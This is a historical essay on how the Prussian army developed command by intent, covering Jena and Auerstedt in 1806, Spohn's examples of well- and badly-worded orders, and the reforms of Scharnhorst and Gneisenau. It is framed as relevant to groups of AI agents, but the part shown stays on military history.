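# How the Prussian army came to command by intent, 1806 to 1914, and which of the causes would act on groups of AI agents

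## What an intent-based order is

Auftragstaktik is a method of military command in which a superior gives a subordinate a task, explains its purpose, and lets him choose how to carry it out. It took shape in the Prussian army during the nineteenth century, passed into the army of the German Empire after 1871, and survives in many Western armies as "mission command". Historians disagree about its age. The common account dates it from Prussia's defeat by Napoleon in 1806, but leading German research dates it from 1858 and later. Anyone who directs the work of many others has to decide how much to prescribe, including the people who now build large groups of AI agents (running copies of an AI model that use tools to pursue tasks over many steps).

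Under Auftragstaktik, or command by intent, a commander tells his subordinates what result he wants and why, and accepts that he will know less about how they are pursuing it. Under the opposite method, command by detailed order, he prescribes their actions, including which road to take, which formation to use and when to move. He then knows where every unit should be and can coordinate their movements, and the method works as long as events follow his plan.

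The German word "Auftragstaktik" is misleading in English. Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, explains "Auftrag" as the purpose and objective, or what one should do. "Taktik" here means that the subordinate commander decides how to do it. The word therefore describes a method of leadership and has little to do with tactics in the English sense, such as a way of attacking a trench. Its advocates also meant the method for directing whole armies on campaign. German military writers first used the word in the 1890s, alongside rivals such as "Auftragsverfahren" (task system), when the army had already been arguing about the method for decades.

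The subordinate must still obey the intent, and Stahel stresses that the concept was never designed to be truly free. An officer whose task is to protect a flank may do it from a wood or a ridge, or by attacking. He may not decide that the flank needs no protection and leave to seek a victory elsewhere. Even armies that profess the same principle differ in how much a superior adds to the intent. Sonnenberger (2015), in *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, observes that German orders today tend to give each unit one purpose and a minimum of tasks, while American orders attach detailed directions to every task.

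### The ladder of command

The superior and the subordinate can be any two neighbours on the ladder of command. In the Prussian infantry of the later nineteenth century it looked roughly like this:

| Unit | Usual make-up | Approximate strength | Usual commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Several corps, often four or five | 120,000 or more | Senior general or royal prince |
| Corps | Two infantry divisions, with cavalry and artillery | 30,000 | General |
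| Division | Two infantry brigades, with cavalry and artillery | 15,000 | Lieutenant-general |
| Brigade | Two regiments | 6,000 | Major-general |
| Regiment | Three battalions | 3,000 | Colonel |
| Battalion | Four companies | 1,000 | Major |
| Company | The basic unit | 250 | Captain |

By 1914 a mobilised corps had grown to about 44,000 men. Even the smaller corps of the 1870s and 1880s, marching on a single road, stretched nearly five miles ahead of its general and twelve miles behind him, and its supply wagons could fill another twelve. No general could supervise a column that long in person, so each commander dealt only with the units directly below his own and kept out of their internal affairs. In peacetime too, a captain decided how to train his recruits and divide up the time, and his superiors inspected the result when the training period ended.

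From the division upwards, commanders had help from the general staff, the trained officers who planned operations, drafted orders and advised. A division had one such officer, while a corps had four, under a chief of staff who was a colonel or lieutenant-colonel. *The Duties of the General Staff* (Bronsart von Schellendorff, 1905) describes the main job of general staff officers as turning the general's ideas into orders and working out the detail, so that the general can concentrate on the enemy. The chief of staff also headed the headquarters, including the supply and medical branches, and kept its departments informed of the military situation.

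Bronsart von Schellendorff insisted that only the general commands and bears responsibility, so the staff officer could only advise. But a staff officer who neglected something could not excuse himself by saying the general had given no order about it. He escaped blame only if he had made a suggestion and the general had rejected it. Fandom's *German General Staff*, an entry in a volunteer-written encyclopedia, describes a stronger safeguard for the chief of staff, the right to object in writing and appeal to the next higher commander. Bronsart's handbook is better evidence of daily practice, and it describes a staff officer who relied on persuasion.

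### Friction

The case for leaving so much to subordinates rests on the view that war disrupts plans. In *On War*, a treatise that influenced the Prussian commanders of 1866 and 1870, Clausewitz called the accidents, errors and delays that separate real war from war on paper "friction". His first illustration is a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of his journey by evening, an easy four or five leagues on a good road with post-horses. At the next station he finds no horses, or bad ones. Then the country turns hilly, night falls, and he is glad to arrive at all.

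Such mishaps are common in an army because it consists of individuals, and even the least important man in a battalion of a thousand can cause a delay. Fog can keep a report from reaching the general, and rain can make a three-hour march take eight. Clausewitz compared action in war to walking in water, where even the most natural movement is hard.

Friction delays both the report going up and the order coming down. The order cycle is the time from an event at the front, through the report and the decision, to the arrival of the resulting order. When the situation changes faster than that, the order is out of date by the time it arrives.

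In his chapter on friction, Clausewitz recommends that the general rely on a strong will, experience, and the feel for a situation that comes with practice. He does not conclude that the general should delegate. He also warns that an iron will crushes the machine along with the obstacles. Later officers turned friction into a rule about how to write orders. One was Clemens Spohn, a Prussian infantry officer who, according to Gudmundsson's *Initiative and Obedience* (2026), had fought in France in 1870 at the age of seventeen. In his 1907 article "The Art of Command", Spohn wrote that in war one should issue every order as if the messenger with a correction will never get through. Gudmundsson's newsletter translates this part of the article under the title *Commander's Intent*.

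### Directive, task and detailed order

Under the German field regulations of Spohn's day, an order should contain everything the subordinate needs to act independently towards the aim, and nothing more. How much an order should contain depends on how far ahead the superior can foresee events.

When a commander can foresee little, he issues a directive, a general instruction that gives the aim and purpose of an operation and leaves out the means. Directives suit an army or a corps facing a campaign. A task is narrower, because it assigns one unit one result within a larger action. In Spohn's first example, a regiment on the march runs into the enemy, and its colonel has to instruct the advance guard, the troops moving ahead of the main body. The colonel should give them a task, such as "The advance guard will delay the enemy." A detailed order would be "The advance guard occupies Hill X and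 from there will engage the enemy."

Suppose the colonel had judged the hill to be 1,000 metres from the enemy. If it is really 1,500 metres away, the advance guard can only waste ammunition from there. If it is within effective rifle range, about 500 metres in 1907, the advance guard's leader must attack or retreat, and Spohn expected either move to destroy the force. In both cases the leader cannot delay the enemy from the hill, and in good conscience he has to ignore the colonel's instruction.

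In practice commanders mixed the forms. General Wilhelm von Blume, another Prussian writer, gave the example of a battalion attacking a farm. Its commander must give each company its part, its point of attack and its general direction, and must fix the timing so that the companies act together. He does well to leave each company's formation to its captain, if he trusts him. A headquarters could also switch forms as the situation required. In 1870 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff, switched from directives to direct orders when he needed two armies to advance in step (Sonnenberger, *Mission Command During the War of Movement in World War I*, 2014).

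### Spohn's hill

In Spohn's clearest case, a regiment attacks with two battalions in front and a third behind. The colonel sees a threat building on the left. Spohn would have him say only, "The Third Battalion will cover the regiment's left flank," because any addition would make the order worse.

A colonel writing an intent-based order may be tempted to add a place. From where he stands, a hill on the left looks like the obvious position, so he orders: "The Third Battalion will occupy Cherry Hill and cover the regiment's left flank." The order may be sound when he gives it, and the major who commands the battalion may have had the same hill in mind.

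Then the attack succeeds and the regiment moves forward, and soon the hill is no longer beside the flank that the battalion is supposed to protect. The major now has two instructions that he cannot both carry out. Staying on the hill leaves the flank open, but following the regiment means abandoning a position that his colonel told him to hold. The colonel can resolve the conflict with a new order, but the major needs it only because of how the colonel worded the first one, and it has to reach him through the friction of battle.

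The shorter order avoids this problem. If the flank moves, the battalion has to move too in order to keep covering it. The major needs no new instruction to do this, and he disobeys nobody. Spohn remarked that few older officers had escaped contradictory orders of this kind.

Spohn thought a good order could name a place when holding that place was the result the commander needed. In another of his cases, a beaten enemy has halted in a small wood facing a defile, a narrow passage that the regiment has to get through. The colonel should tell his leading battalion to take possession of the wood, because that is the result he needs. He must not say "attack the wood", since the enemy may already be leaving and an assault would force them to fight again. In *Learning the Art of Command*, the last part of the article, the same fault of ordering an attack instead of stating the result does greater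 harm. A colonel who wants to break off a losing fight orders his reserve battalion to attack the enemy's right flank. The battalion attacks even if the enemy has by then given up their own advance, and the colonel has wasted his reserve on a fight he was trying to leave. The battalion commander could not have known better, because the colonel did not tell him in the order that the aim was to get away.

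But Spohn was an advocate, and he invented his cases. In his story, only the Third Battalion has a use for Cherry Hill. If a neighbouring regiment were counting on friendly troops there, the major's sensible move forward would disrupt that regiment's plan, and he might never learn of it. A stated purpose includes only what the superior thought to include, which is why Blume's battalion commander fixes times and directions as well as aims. The officers who wanted binding, uniform forms of attack for the whole army had a similar worry.

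### When a subordinate may depart from an order

Events will overtake some orders, however well a superior words them. The principle then requires the subordinate to depart from the order under certain conditions. *What's the Matter with Innere Führung* (2016), an article on the leadership philosophy of today's German army, gives two: the situation has fundamentally changed, and the subordinate cannot consult his superior. Sonnenberger adds that the subordinate must report what he has done as soon as possible and answer for it afterwards. His test for a fundamental change is whether the superior would have given the same task if he had known how things would turn out.

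The infantry regulations of 1906 seem to give subordinates more freedom. In Sonnenberger's translation, a subordinate has a duty to alter an order when the superior who gave it could not see the circumstances well enough or when events have made it obsolete. He must report the change and carries full responsibility for it. The passage does not require that the superior be out of reach. But the drafters warned against arbitrary decisions and against officers who put their belief that they knew better ahead of obedience. They also told leaders that inaction is a worse fault than a mistake in the choice of means, which pushes an officer in doubt towards acting.

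Sonnenberger describes a further kind of departure, in which the officer goes beyond even his superior's intent. He may see an opportunity his superior never imagined, or judge that continuing will bring losses out of all proportion to any gain. Doctrine contains no rule for this, so the officer can rely only on his professional judgment.

Initiative is hard to tell from disobedience because the officer who departs from an order is the first to judge whether he should. He decides whether the situation has changed fundamentally and what his superior would have wanted. Everyone else judges later, knowing how the fight ended. Sonnenberger finds that in the historical cases success or failure tended to settle whether a departure had been valid, but an officer doesn't know the outcome when he has to choose. Spohn illustrated a different difficulty in peacetime with an imagined captain on exercise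 who moves his company from its assigned spot because it lacks cover. Under real shellfire no superior would blame him, but on a training ground the superior may simply take offence without even asking for his reasons.

The historian Marco Sigg, whose research Stahel summarises, also found that the line was thin and that officers treated it differently according to rank. In the three German divisions of the Second World War that he studied, junior commanders seldom acted without consulting a superior, and a 1944 training document gave the proper proportions as 95 per cent adherence to orders and 5 per cent deviation. Senior commanders went well beyond their orders, sometimes against the intent behind them. Some claimed to be obeying a general instruction "to destroy the enemy", which was broad enough to allow almost anything they might have wanted to do.

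## The defeat at Jena and Auerstedt, 1806

The common account of Auftragstaktik begins on 14 October 1806, when the French beat the Prussian army twice, on fields about fifteen miles apart in central Germany. Napoleon defeated a Prussian and Saxon flank force at Jena. Marshal Louis-Nicolas Davout, with a single corps, beat the main Prussian army at Auerstedt, to the north. The French entered Berlin eleven days later.

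Much of what happened at Jena and Auerstedt suggests that the Prussians lost because their senior commanders could not settle on a plan and, at Jena, because the French outnumbered them. Some of it also fits the usual explanation, that Prussian officers, unlike the French, had learned to wait for orders rather than act without them. If that explanation is right, the remedy was to teach Prussian officers to act without orders, and command by intent was an almost obvious response to the defeat.

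The strengths and losses below come from History of War's *Battle of Jena, 14 October 1806* and *Battle of Auerstädt, 14 October 1806*. Other counts differ by a few thousand.

| | Jena | Auerstedt |
|---|---|---|
| French strength | About 46,000 at dawn, 96,000 by 12.30 | About 29,000 |
| Prussian and Saxon strength | About 39,000, and 15,000 more who arrived too late | 60,000 to 63,000, of whom about 50,000 fought |
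| French losses | 5,000 | 7,052 killed and wounded |
| Prussian and Saxon losses | 11,000 killed and wounded, 15,000 prisoners | About 15,000 killed and wounded, 3,000 prisoners |

### A divided command

Prussia had 210,000 soldiers on paper, but Clausewitz, then a young captain, reckoned that detachments in Poland and Silesia left no more than 110,000 to face Napoleon. King Frederick William III split these men into three commands, according to the history magazine site HistoryNet, which cites Clausewitz's figures. The Duke of Brunswick, aged 71, had 60,000 men, Prince Hohenlohe, aged 60, had 22,000, and General Ernst von Rüchel had 28,000. World History Encyclopedia's *Battle of Jena-Auerstedt* puts Hohenlohe's force at 45,000, including the Saxons. According to a history reproduced on the website Weapons and Warfare, the troops of East Prussia stayed at home to watch the Russians, although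 Russia was supposed to be Prussia's ally.

Brunswick commanded all three forces in name only. The king travelled with the main army and called the councils of war. Three officers, Phull, Massenbach and Gerhard von Scharnhorst, shared the work of chief of staff and disagreed about what to do. The headquarters debated five main plans and took more than a month to fix the order of battle, the list of which units served under whom. The king also approved a regrouping of the army into divisions after the campaign had begun. Soefje's *Prussian Reformist Sentiment Before 1806* points out that reorganising on the march caused a great deal of confusion.

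Another history on Weapons and Warfare describes decisions that commanders modified or ignored, and orders so vague that an unwilling general could read them as he liked. This gave the generals some freedom, but a directive needs an aim, and the Prussian leaders had not agreed on one in September 1806.

Brunswick was not in position to attack the French until the first days of October, and by then Napoleon had mobilised. The same account estimates that Brunswick could have attacked a month earlier. Prussian supply also broke down. Funck, a Saxon officer, recalled that the troops had no bread for three days before Jena.

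Napoleon crossed the wooded hills of Thuringia in three columns from 8 October and came round the Prussians' left flank, between them and Berlin. On the morning of 13 October the Prussians learned that he had troops at Naumburg, and the king summoned his generals. One proposal was to unite the army at Jena and attack. History of War estimates that it would have met about 56,000 French there early the next day, before Marshals Ney and Soult could bring up their corps, and would have outnumbered them. The council decided that the main army would withdraw north through Auerstedt while Hohenlohe stayed near Jena to delay the French.

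### Jena

Napoleon too misread the position, taking Hohenlohe's force for the main Prussian army, and ordered most of his men to concentrate against it. During the night Marshal Lannes's corps and the Imperial Guard climbed the Landgrafenberg, a steep hill above Jena that the Prussians had not occupied in strength. The French widened the one track up the slope and hauled their guns to the top.

Lannes attacked in fog soon after six. General Tauentzien, who held the nearest villages with 6,000 to 8,000 men, ran short of ammunition and fell back. He then counterattacked and retook the villages, but lost some of them again. At about ten he saw French troops coming round both his flanks and withdrew to the main body. At about the same time General Holtzendorff, who was guarding a river crossing four miles away with 5,000 men, marched towards the sound of the guns. He ran into Soult's corps, which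 drove him north.

At about eleven Ney arrived with 3,000 men and charged without orders. He captured a battery and the village of Vierzehnheiligen, then advanced past it until he was alone in front of the French line. His men formed square, a defensive block facing all four ways, as 45 squadrons of Prussian cavalry and 11 battalions of infantry swept around them. Napoleon had few reserves on the field and had to send parts of two other corps to get Ney out.

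The Prussians now had some 20,000 infantry in a strong position, facing a stretched French line. Hohenlohe halted them to wait for Rüchel, who was coming from Weimar with 15,000 men. The infantry stood in the open and exchanged fire with the French, but suffered heavier losses because French artillery and skirmishers (infantry who fight spread out, using cover) could shoot into their close ranks. By 12.30 another 42,000 French had reached the field, and soon after one o'clock Napoleon attacked along the whole line. Hohenlohe ordered a retreat, the French guns and cavalry caught his men as they withdrew, and by 2.30 the main battle was over.

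Rüchel's march is a good example of a slow order cycle. He received the summons at nine and marched for an hour. He then spent an hour changing from marching order into fighting order, during which he received a message from Hohenlohe that all was going well. He set off again at eleven, covered three miles by noon, and only then had the first sign of trouble. He was ready to fight at 1.30, four and a half hours after the summons. Hohenlohe, who had lost his own army by then, took command of Rüchel's troops and led them forward. By about three o'clock they had collapsed too.

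History of War treats Hohenlohe's halt as a relic of slow and stately warfare that gave Napoleon the initiative. But Hohenlohe's task was to delay the French, which did not require a grand attack, and he had good reason to want 15,000 more men before making one. Still, infantry standing in the open under fire were badly placed either to delay the French or to wait for more men. He could instead have attacked while the French were weak or drawn back towards Rüchel.

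### Auerstedt

Davout had orders to march through Auerstedt towards Apolda, which would bring him behind the Prussians at Jena. Brunswick's army was coming the other way along the same road. Their cavalry collided in fog at about seven in the morning. When the fog lifted, Davout's leading division, under General Gudin, was facing the front of an army twice the size of Davout's whole corps.

The Prussians wasted their advantage by attacking piecemeal. General Blücher's cavalry charged before the infantry was ready, and the French squares around the village of Hassenhausen drove it back. General Schmettau's division then advanced, but paused so that General Wartensleben's could come up beside it. The delay let Davout bring his second division into line. When the two Prussian divisions attacked together at about ten, Wartensleben routed a French regiment and for a short time could have outflanked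 Davout's left, but the Prussians attacked the centre instead.

The Prussians then lost their commanders. Scharnhorst, Brunswick's chief of staff, was visiting Schmettau's division when Schmettau was wounded, and he took it over. He was therefore away from headquarters when Brunswick was mortally wounded. Field Marshal Möllendorff, the king's elderly military adviser, was soon out of action as well. Command passed to the king while Scharnhorst, the staff officer best able to carry on Brunswick's plan, was leading a division on the left wing.

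When the Prince of Orange's division arrived at about eleven, Frederick William split it between different parts of the line. At that stage the Prussians still had 14 battalions, 5 cavalry squadrons and 3 artillery batteries that had not fought. According to History of War, a skilful attack with them could have averted defeat, but the king refused to attack because he was convinced that he was facing Napoleon himself.

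Davout attacked at about noon. His third division had come up, broken a Prussian infantry assault and beaten off five cavalry charges. He now advanced along the whole line with both wings forward. By 4.30 he had pushed the Prussians back to Auerstedt and lost about a quarter of his corps. The Prussians left the field in fair order, but their retreat became disorderly when they ran into the troops fleeing from Jena.

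Nobody had told Davout to fight the main Prussian army. Napoleon was fifteen miles away and thought he was fighting it himself, so any instruction he sent would have been based on that mistake. But Davout knew that the emperor wanted to cut off the Prussian retreat, and he held to that aim in circumstances that Napoleon had not foreseen. He could do so because a French corps had infantry, cavalry and artillery and could fight alone for a day. When one of his officers brought the news to Jena that evening, Napoleon at first refused to believe it.

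### Bernadotte between the battles

Marshal Bernadotte's corps spent the day marching between the two battlefields and fought in neither battle. Early that morning Bernadotte had been close to Davout. According to a postscript to the order that sent Davout to Apolda, quoted by History of War, the two corps could march together if Bernadotte was with Davout, but Napoleon hoped that Bernadotte would already be at Dornburg, where he had been told to go. Davout passed this on to Bernadotte, who went to Dornburg, a river crossing between the two battlefields, and continued towards Apolda.

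Davout never forgave Bernadotte, and Napoleon later called his conduct disgraceful. But Bernadotte's last written orders sent him to Dornburg, and a search of the headquarters papers found no order to march with Davout. The postscript allowed him to stay with Davout but said that the emperor would rather he went to Dornburg. He could also claim that his march had some effect, because his troops appeared on the Prussians' line of retreat from Jena. Some writers have suspected Napoleon of blaming Bernadotte to avoid being blamed himself for leaving Davout to fight alone.

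Bernadotte's defence is strong until he was told that Davout was in difficulty. The situation had then changed fundamentally, and by the later German test he should have asked what Napoleon would have ordered had he known. But Bernadotte did not believe the report, because Napoleon had said the main Prussian army was at Jena, so it could hardly be facing Davout. A commander who trusts his superior's picture of the enemy will see no reason to depart from his superior's order, however much freedom he has. Napoleon had also instructed Bernadotte to support Lannes if he heard heavy fighting, which makes his absence from both battles harder to excuse.

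### What lost the battles

The most senior Prussian commanders did most of the waiting that hurt their army so badly. Hohenlohe was in command on the field at Jena. At Auerstedt the king refused to attack, and he had no superior whose orders he could have been waiting for. Among the lower-ranking commanders, Tauentzien counterattacked and withdrew sensibly, and Holtzendorff marched toward the sound of the fighting, apparently on his own decision. Blücher, if anything, showed too much initiative, because he charged before he had infantry to support him.

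The unused reserve at Auerstedt is the best evidence for the usual lesson. General Kalckreuth commanded it and might have led it forward when Brunswick fell and the command faltered. But once the king had taken over and refused to attack, Kalckreuth could have attacked only by defying him, which even the German infantry regulations of 1906 did not allow.

Being outnumbered explains much of the Prussian defeat at Jena. Even if Hohenlohe had attacked at noon and broken the line in front of him, he would have met tens of thousands of fresh French troops within the hour. But the French advantage was smaller than it looks, since fewer than half of Napoleon's 96,000 men fought. It was also partly the Prussians' own doing, because the council of 13 October had sent the larger army away. Numbers cannot explain the defeat at Auerstedt, where the Prussians outnumbered Davout two to one.

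Brunswick was too slow to catch the French before they mobilised. But a third account on Weapons and Warfare argues that by October only more delay could have saved Prussia, because the promised Russian corps had not arrived. The government had rushed into war before its ally could help, and the army had then moved too slowly to strike before the enemy was ready. A firm decision to attack early or to wait for the Russians would have been better, and only the king and his closest advisers could have made it.

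On this evidence, the Prussians lost Auerstedt because of their high command, and Jena because of both their high command and Napoleon's superior numbers. Subordinates' unwillingness to move without orders explains little of either defeat. The evidence better supports the half of the lesson about the French. Martin van Creveld, a historian of military command, observed in *Command in War* (1985) that Napoleon knew nothing of the main action that day, forgot about two of his corps and sent no orders to at least one more. He still won, largely because Davout did not need his direction. The same habit of acting without orders also led to Ney's charge, which nearly broke the French line.

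Clausewitz came to think that even this kind of analysis missed the point. He fought at Auerstedt, led part of the rearguard for a time during the retreat, and then spent ten months as a prisoner of war. His first articles on the campaign, in 1807, described it as an honest and courageous effort against a much stronger opponent. He even defended the decision to take the offensive as the best way for a weaker army to multiply its strength.

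Some fifteen years later Clausewitz wrote a far harsher study, declaring that Prussia "was wrecked by its institutions". According to Moran (2010), an essay on Clausewitz's histories of Napoleon's wars, he now blamed the government for missing the chance to fight alongside Austria and Russia in 1805, and for standing alone a year later. He argued that because the state had never trained its people for war, it could not defend the country in depth and had to stake its only army on an attack. The attack was absurd, because even a victory would have settled nothing when Napoleon had other armies and Prussia could not have replaced its losses in time to meet the next one.

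Clausewitz called the senior Prussian general at Jena a man "suited to carry out the orders of others". An army that fills its highest posts with such men will have nobody to take charge when a plan fails. His remark comes closer to the usual lesson, that captains and majors needed more freedom, but it is about how Prussia chose its generals and doesn't establish that lesson.

Moran thinks Clausewitz's later study is too scornful, even of the quality of the rope in Prussia's arsenals, but that Clausewitz saw the politics of 1806 clearly enough. Clausewitz was not neutral by then, because he had belonged to Scharnhorst's circle of reformers and criticism of the old institutions supported his friends' case.

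### Reform before the defeat

Before 1806 most Prussian officers had a reasonable argument for leaving the army as it was. They had fought the French from 1792 to 1795 and believed they had won most of the engagements, a belief that *Testing the Narrative of Prussian Decline* (Age of Revolutions, 2021) says they held "with some justification". At Pirmasens and Kaiserslautern the old linear tactics had beaten French columns and skirmishers. But Napoleon's way of war at its height was very different from what they had faced in those years.

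Even so, Soefje finds that officers had discussed or proposed all the reforms of 1807 to 1813 before the Jena campaign. Much of the debate took place in the Military Society of Berlin, which met under Scharnhorst, a Hanoverian who had joined the Prussian service in 1801. Hermann von Boyen, a future minister of war, won its essay prize in 1804 with a proposal to train the third rank of every infantry battalion to skirmish. Those men could hardly fire their muskets in the traditional three-deep line anyway, and Boyen argued that any battalion might face a fight in which only skirmishing worked. Heinrich von Bülow went further and wanted all infantry to fight in open order. He also attacked Frederick the Great and the reigning king in print, and the king had him imprisoned a month before Jena.

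Some proposals were adopted. Massenbach had called for a modern general staff in 1795, and he sent the king a memorandum in January 1802. The king circulated the plan among his senior generals and approved nearly all of it in November 1803. Scharnhorst widened the education of young officers to include history, logic and philosophy, with little opposition. He also argued for divisions on the French model, but the king saw no need for them in 1801 and agreed to them only when the army was already marching to war.

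Approved reforms did not always change much. By 1805 each corps had a chief of staff, but Weber (2015), in *The Reorganization of the Prussian Army After 1807*, describes how conservative generals refused to give these "college-men" real authority, and how the king knew this and did not insist. Her account of the years before Jena is darker than Soefje's, and describes a few timid reforms in a state that had stopped developing. The two accounts are compatible, because the reformers' ideas were circulating, but the men who held them were a minority that depended on the goodwill of generals who disliked them.

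The defeat discredited many opponents of reform, persuaded the king that Prussia's survival was at stake, and brought Scharnhorst and his friends into the posts from which they rebuilt the army after 1807. Soefje stresses that resistance to a national army of citizens continued even after Jena, because such an army threatened the position of the nobility and the crown.

Most of the reformers' proposals concerned skirmishers, divisions, the staff, schooling and conscription. A general could have accepted all of these without giving his subordinates more freedom to decide how to carry out their orders. Weber reports that Scharnhorst wanted educated officers, promoted on merit, to have freedom in command, which is the closest the debates before 1806 came to command by intent.

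## The reforms after 1807 and the order of 1858

Prussia lost almost half its territory in the peace that Napoleon imposed at Tilsit in 1807. The kingdom also had to pay reparations, accept a French occupation and limit the size of its army. Frederick William III set up a Military Reorganisation Commission under Scharnhorst and appointed conservative officers to it as well as reformers. Weber recounts that the reformers' work ranged from military justice and conscription to a new war ministry.

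The changes relevant to command were the new rules for choosing and educating officers, the sending of staff officers to field units, the infantry regulations of 1812, and the way one of the reformers, August Neidhardt von Gneisenau, directed an army of several corps against Napoleon. Auftragstaktik is hard to trace back to these changes because the army let much of the reformers' work lapse in the forty years after Napoleon's fall. In December 1858 Prussia's ruler had to tell his generals to stop interfering with the officers below them.

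### Choosing and schooling officers

Before 1806 the Prussian army chose its officers mainly by birth, and Scharnhorst had a low opinion of the result. "Most families select their most incompetent sons to become officers," he wrote (quoted in Schoy, 2011, *The Bundeswehr in the 21st Century*). The reformers introduced a test of merit. An applicant now entered the ranks as an officer candidate and sat a competitive written examination. The officers of his regiment then had to accept him, and the king had to approve (Bender, 2016, *Non-Technical Military Innovation*). The officers could presumably still reject a clever man because they disliked his background.

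Scharnhorst wanted educated officers inside a firm chain of command. He considered whether soldiers should elect their non-commissioned officers, who would then elect the junior officers, but recommended against it because he thought elected superiors could not keep discipline.

In Schoy's account, Scharnhorst saw the military profession as a complex intellectual skill and hoped that study would produce a "thinking officer" who pushed progress in the army on his own initiative. Schoy is describing the period before the defeat, when Scharnhorst had given up on persuading the senior generals and turned to educating younger men who would press for reform. This kind of initiative does not by itself imply command by intent, because an officer could think for himself about how the army should change and still wait for orders in battle.

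Scharnhorst's lessons from Napoleon are better evidence. According to Görtemaker's essay on Moltke and the military thought of his century, *Helmuth von Moltke und das militärische Führungsdenken im 19. Jahrhundert*, Scharnhorst concluded that surprise and calculated recklessness explained many of Napoleon's victories better than superior strategy did. He therefore demanded that both the high command and the officers below it be ready to take surprising, independent action within set limits, and he wanted their training to prepare them for it. This comes close to the later principle, but it lacks the idea that the superior's purpose sets the limits, so that a subordinate can work out for himself where they lie when the situation changes.

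The reformers also read Antoine-Henri Jomini, a Swiss writer who tried to turn Napoleon's campaigns into a science with rules. Napoleon remarked that Jomini had cheated him of the innermost secrets of his strategy but had seen only its general rules. Scharnhorst, studying the same campaigns, gave more weight to a commander's imagination and his troops' morale. He did not think war followed rules that a headquarters could prescribe to everyone, so he also needed officers with judgement below the high command.

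### Staff officers in the field

When Scharnhorst reorganised the war ministry in 1809, he created a department to plan mobilisation and operations, oversee peacetime training, and take charge of reconnaissance and maps. He ran it himself, and it became the core of the general staff. He influenced its officers through war games and staff exercises. The army then began regularly sending them to units as adjutants, to spread their chief's ideas as widely as possible.

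A commander can write a short order if he knows how the recipient will understand it. Two officers who have done the same exercises under the same teacher are more likely to read "cover the left flank" the same way. The staff system was probably the reformers' most useful contribution to command by intent, even if they did not build it for that purpose.

The general staff could serve tight control just as well. Bender presents it as Prussia's answer to Napoleon's personal genius, because it let a group of trained men plan what Napoleon had to plan alone. He quotes a description of Scharnhorst's staff officers as "a sort of central nervous system" for planning and control. According to the same passage, Scharnhorst also wanted them to be eager for independent action. Those aims can conflict. A chief of staff with trained officers in every headquarters could use them to explain his purpose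 or to make sure everyone followed his orders exactly.

The staffs of the time were small, which limited how much they could prescribe. *Army of Silesia Mid-August 1813*, a list of the officers at one army's headquarters, names Gneisenau as chief of staff, Colonel von Müffling as quartermaster, and seven general staff officers under them. Nine men could hardly work out the movements of every brigade in an army, so the corps had to plan the movements of their own brigades.

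### The infantry regulations of 1812

General Ludwig Yorck von Wartenburg did most of the work on the infantry drill regulations of 1812. Sonnenberger compares the Prussian regulations across the century and finds that those of 1812 were still a drill book. They consisted of exercises for every level from the single soldier to the brigade, and did not distinguish parade drill from battle drill. But they introduced columns and skirmishers, and gave cavalry and artillery a part in supporting the infantry.

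The chapter on skirmishing is the part that matters for command. It describes a soldier who is usually on his own, with "no mechanistic formation" to guide his movement. He needs to shoot well and move nimbly, but also to have judgement, cunning, self-confidence, and boldness in the right place.

The skirmisher had this freedom because nobody could direct him closely. Men standing shoulder to shoulder can hear commands and copy their neighbours, but skirmishers spread out along a hedge often can't hear the officer, and each sees different ground. Boyen had made a similar point in 1804.

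The regulations gave that freedom to the private soldier in a skirmish line, while the major behind him still had set forms for moving his closed ranks. Sonnenberger thinks independence later spread from the skirmish line to leaders at every level, as firepower forced whole units to disperse. He traces a separate development among the generals, who had to act alone because armies had grown and covered more ground. If he is right, Yorck's chapter was a small start to the tactical half of Auftragstaktik, and independence took most of the century to reach the captains and majors.

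### Gneisenau and the Army of Silesia

Prussia went back to war with Napoleon in 1813. Scharnhorst died that summer, and Gneisenau took over as chief of staff. His commander in the Army of Silesia was Blücher, who had charged too early at Auerstedt.

Gneisenau spent June and July away from Blücher. The king had made him military governor of Silesia, to defend the province and raise its militia. If the anti-French coalition fell apart and the Russians withdrew into Poland, he planned to put the Prussian army in the mountains of Upper Silesia, supported by three fortresses, and fight to the last man. Blücher wanted him back at headquarters and begged him, "Return to me when the feud resumes" (quoted in Leggiere, *Napoleon and the Struggle for Germany*, 2015). Eight years earlier, many Prussian generals had refused to give their chiefs of staff any real authority.

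Gneisenau matters in the history of Auftragstaktik because of how he directed corps that marched and fought apart. Sonnenberger quotes a description of the technique of command that Gneisenau and Scharnhorst developed, in which the commander stated the objective clearly and comprehensively while "always leaving room for individual initiative and freedom of action." A corps commander who received such an order, called a directive, could carry on even if his next message from headquarters failed to arrive.

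Some of the orders that the allied headquarters sent out in 1813 were more prescriptive than this. *Gall Fol 183*, a library's description of a manuscript volume, covers orders for the allied armies between May and November, including some from Blücher and Gneisenau. Two of the orders are tables that match each corps with its leader and the place where it had to be. They contain no guidance for a general who cannot reach his assigned place. The tables do not refute the usual picture of Gneisenau, because any headquarters has to assign places when several corps share a few roads, and he may not have drawn them up.

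Gneisenau's headquarters also did not always share its purpose in advance. That autumn the staff had long been considering a march to the north, but kept the idea so secret that the announcement astonished the whole army, and many officers disliked it. There were good reasons to hide a bold plan from the enemy, but a corps commander who first heard of the aim when he had to start marching could not have used it to guide his earlier decisions. Gneisenau also directed Russian corps, whose generals had not passed through Scharnhorst's schools.

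Görtemaker treats the campaigns of 1813 to 1815 as proof that the reformers could turn their ideas into victories. Sonnenberger also dates the change from 1806, but he leaves these campaigns out of his study of initiative because Prussia fought them as part of a coalition and its reforms were only partly in effect. The same caution seems right for Gneisenau's directives. Gneisenau probably did give his corps commanders an aim and some latitude, but that was the practice of one gifted chief of staff. The only Prussian regulations of the time that mentioned individual judgement were for skirmishers.

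### The reaction after 1815

After 1815 Prussia stayed out of major wars for almost fifty years. It mobilised several times between 1830 and 1859 for wars it did not enter, and its troops helped put down the revolution of 1848 and 1849. Moltke was one of very few Prussian officers of his generation to see a real campaign, which he did in Turkish service, at the battle of Nisib in 1839.

The general staff soon lost influence. Gneisenau and his successor Karl von Grolman left it much as Scharnhorst had, unfinished and squeezed between the war ministry and the king's personal military advisers. In 1821 the king took the staff out of the ministry and appointed Müffling, who had served under Gneisenau, as its chief and his own highest adviser on the conduct of war. This formally raised the staff's standing and eventually let it take the lead in planning. But the chief had no right to report to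 the king in person, as every corps commander had been able to do since 1808, and for decades he had less influence than they did.

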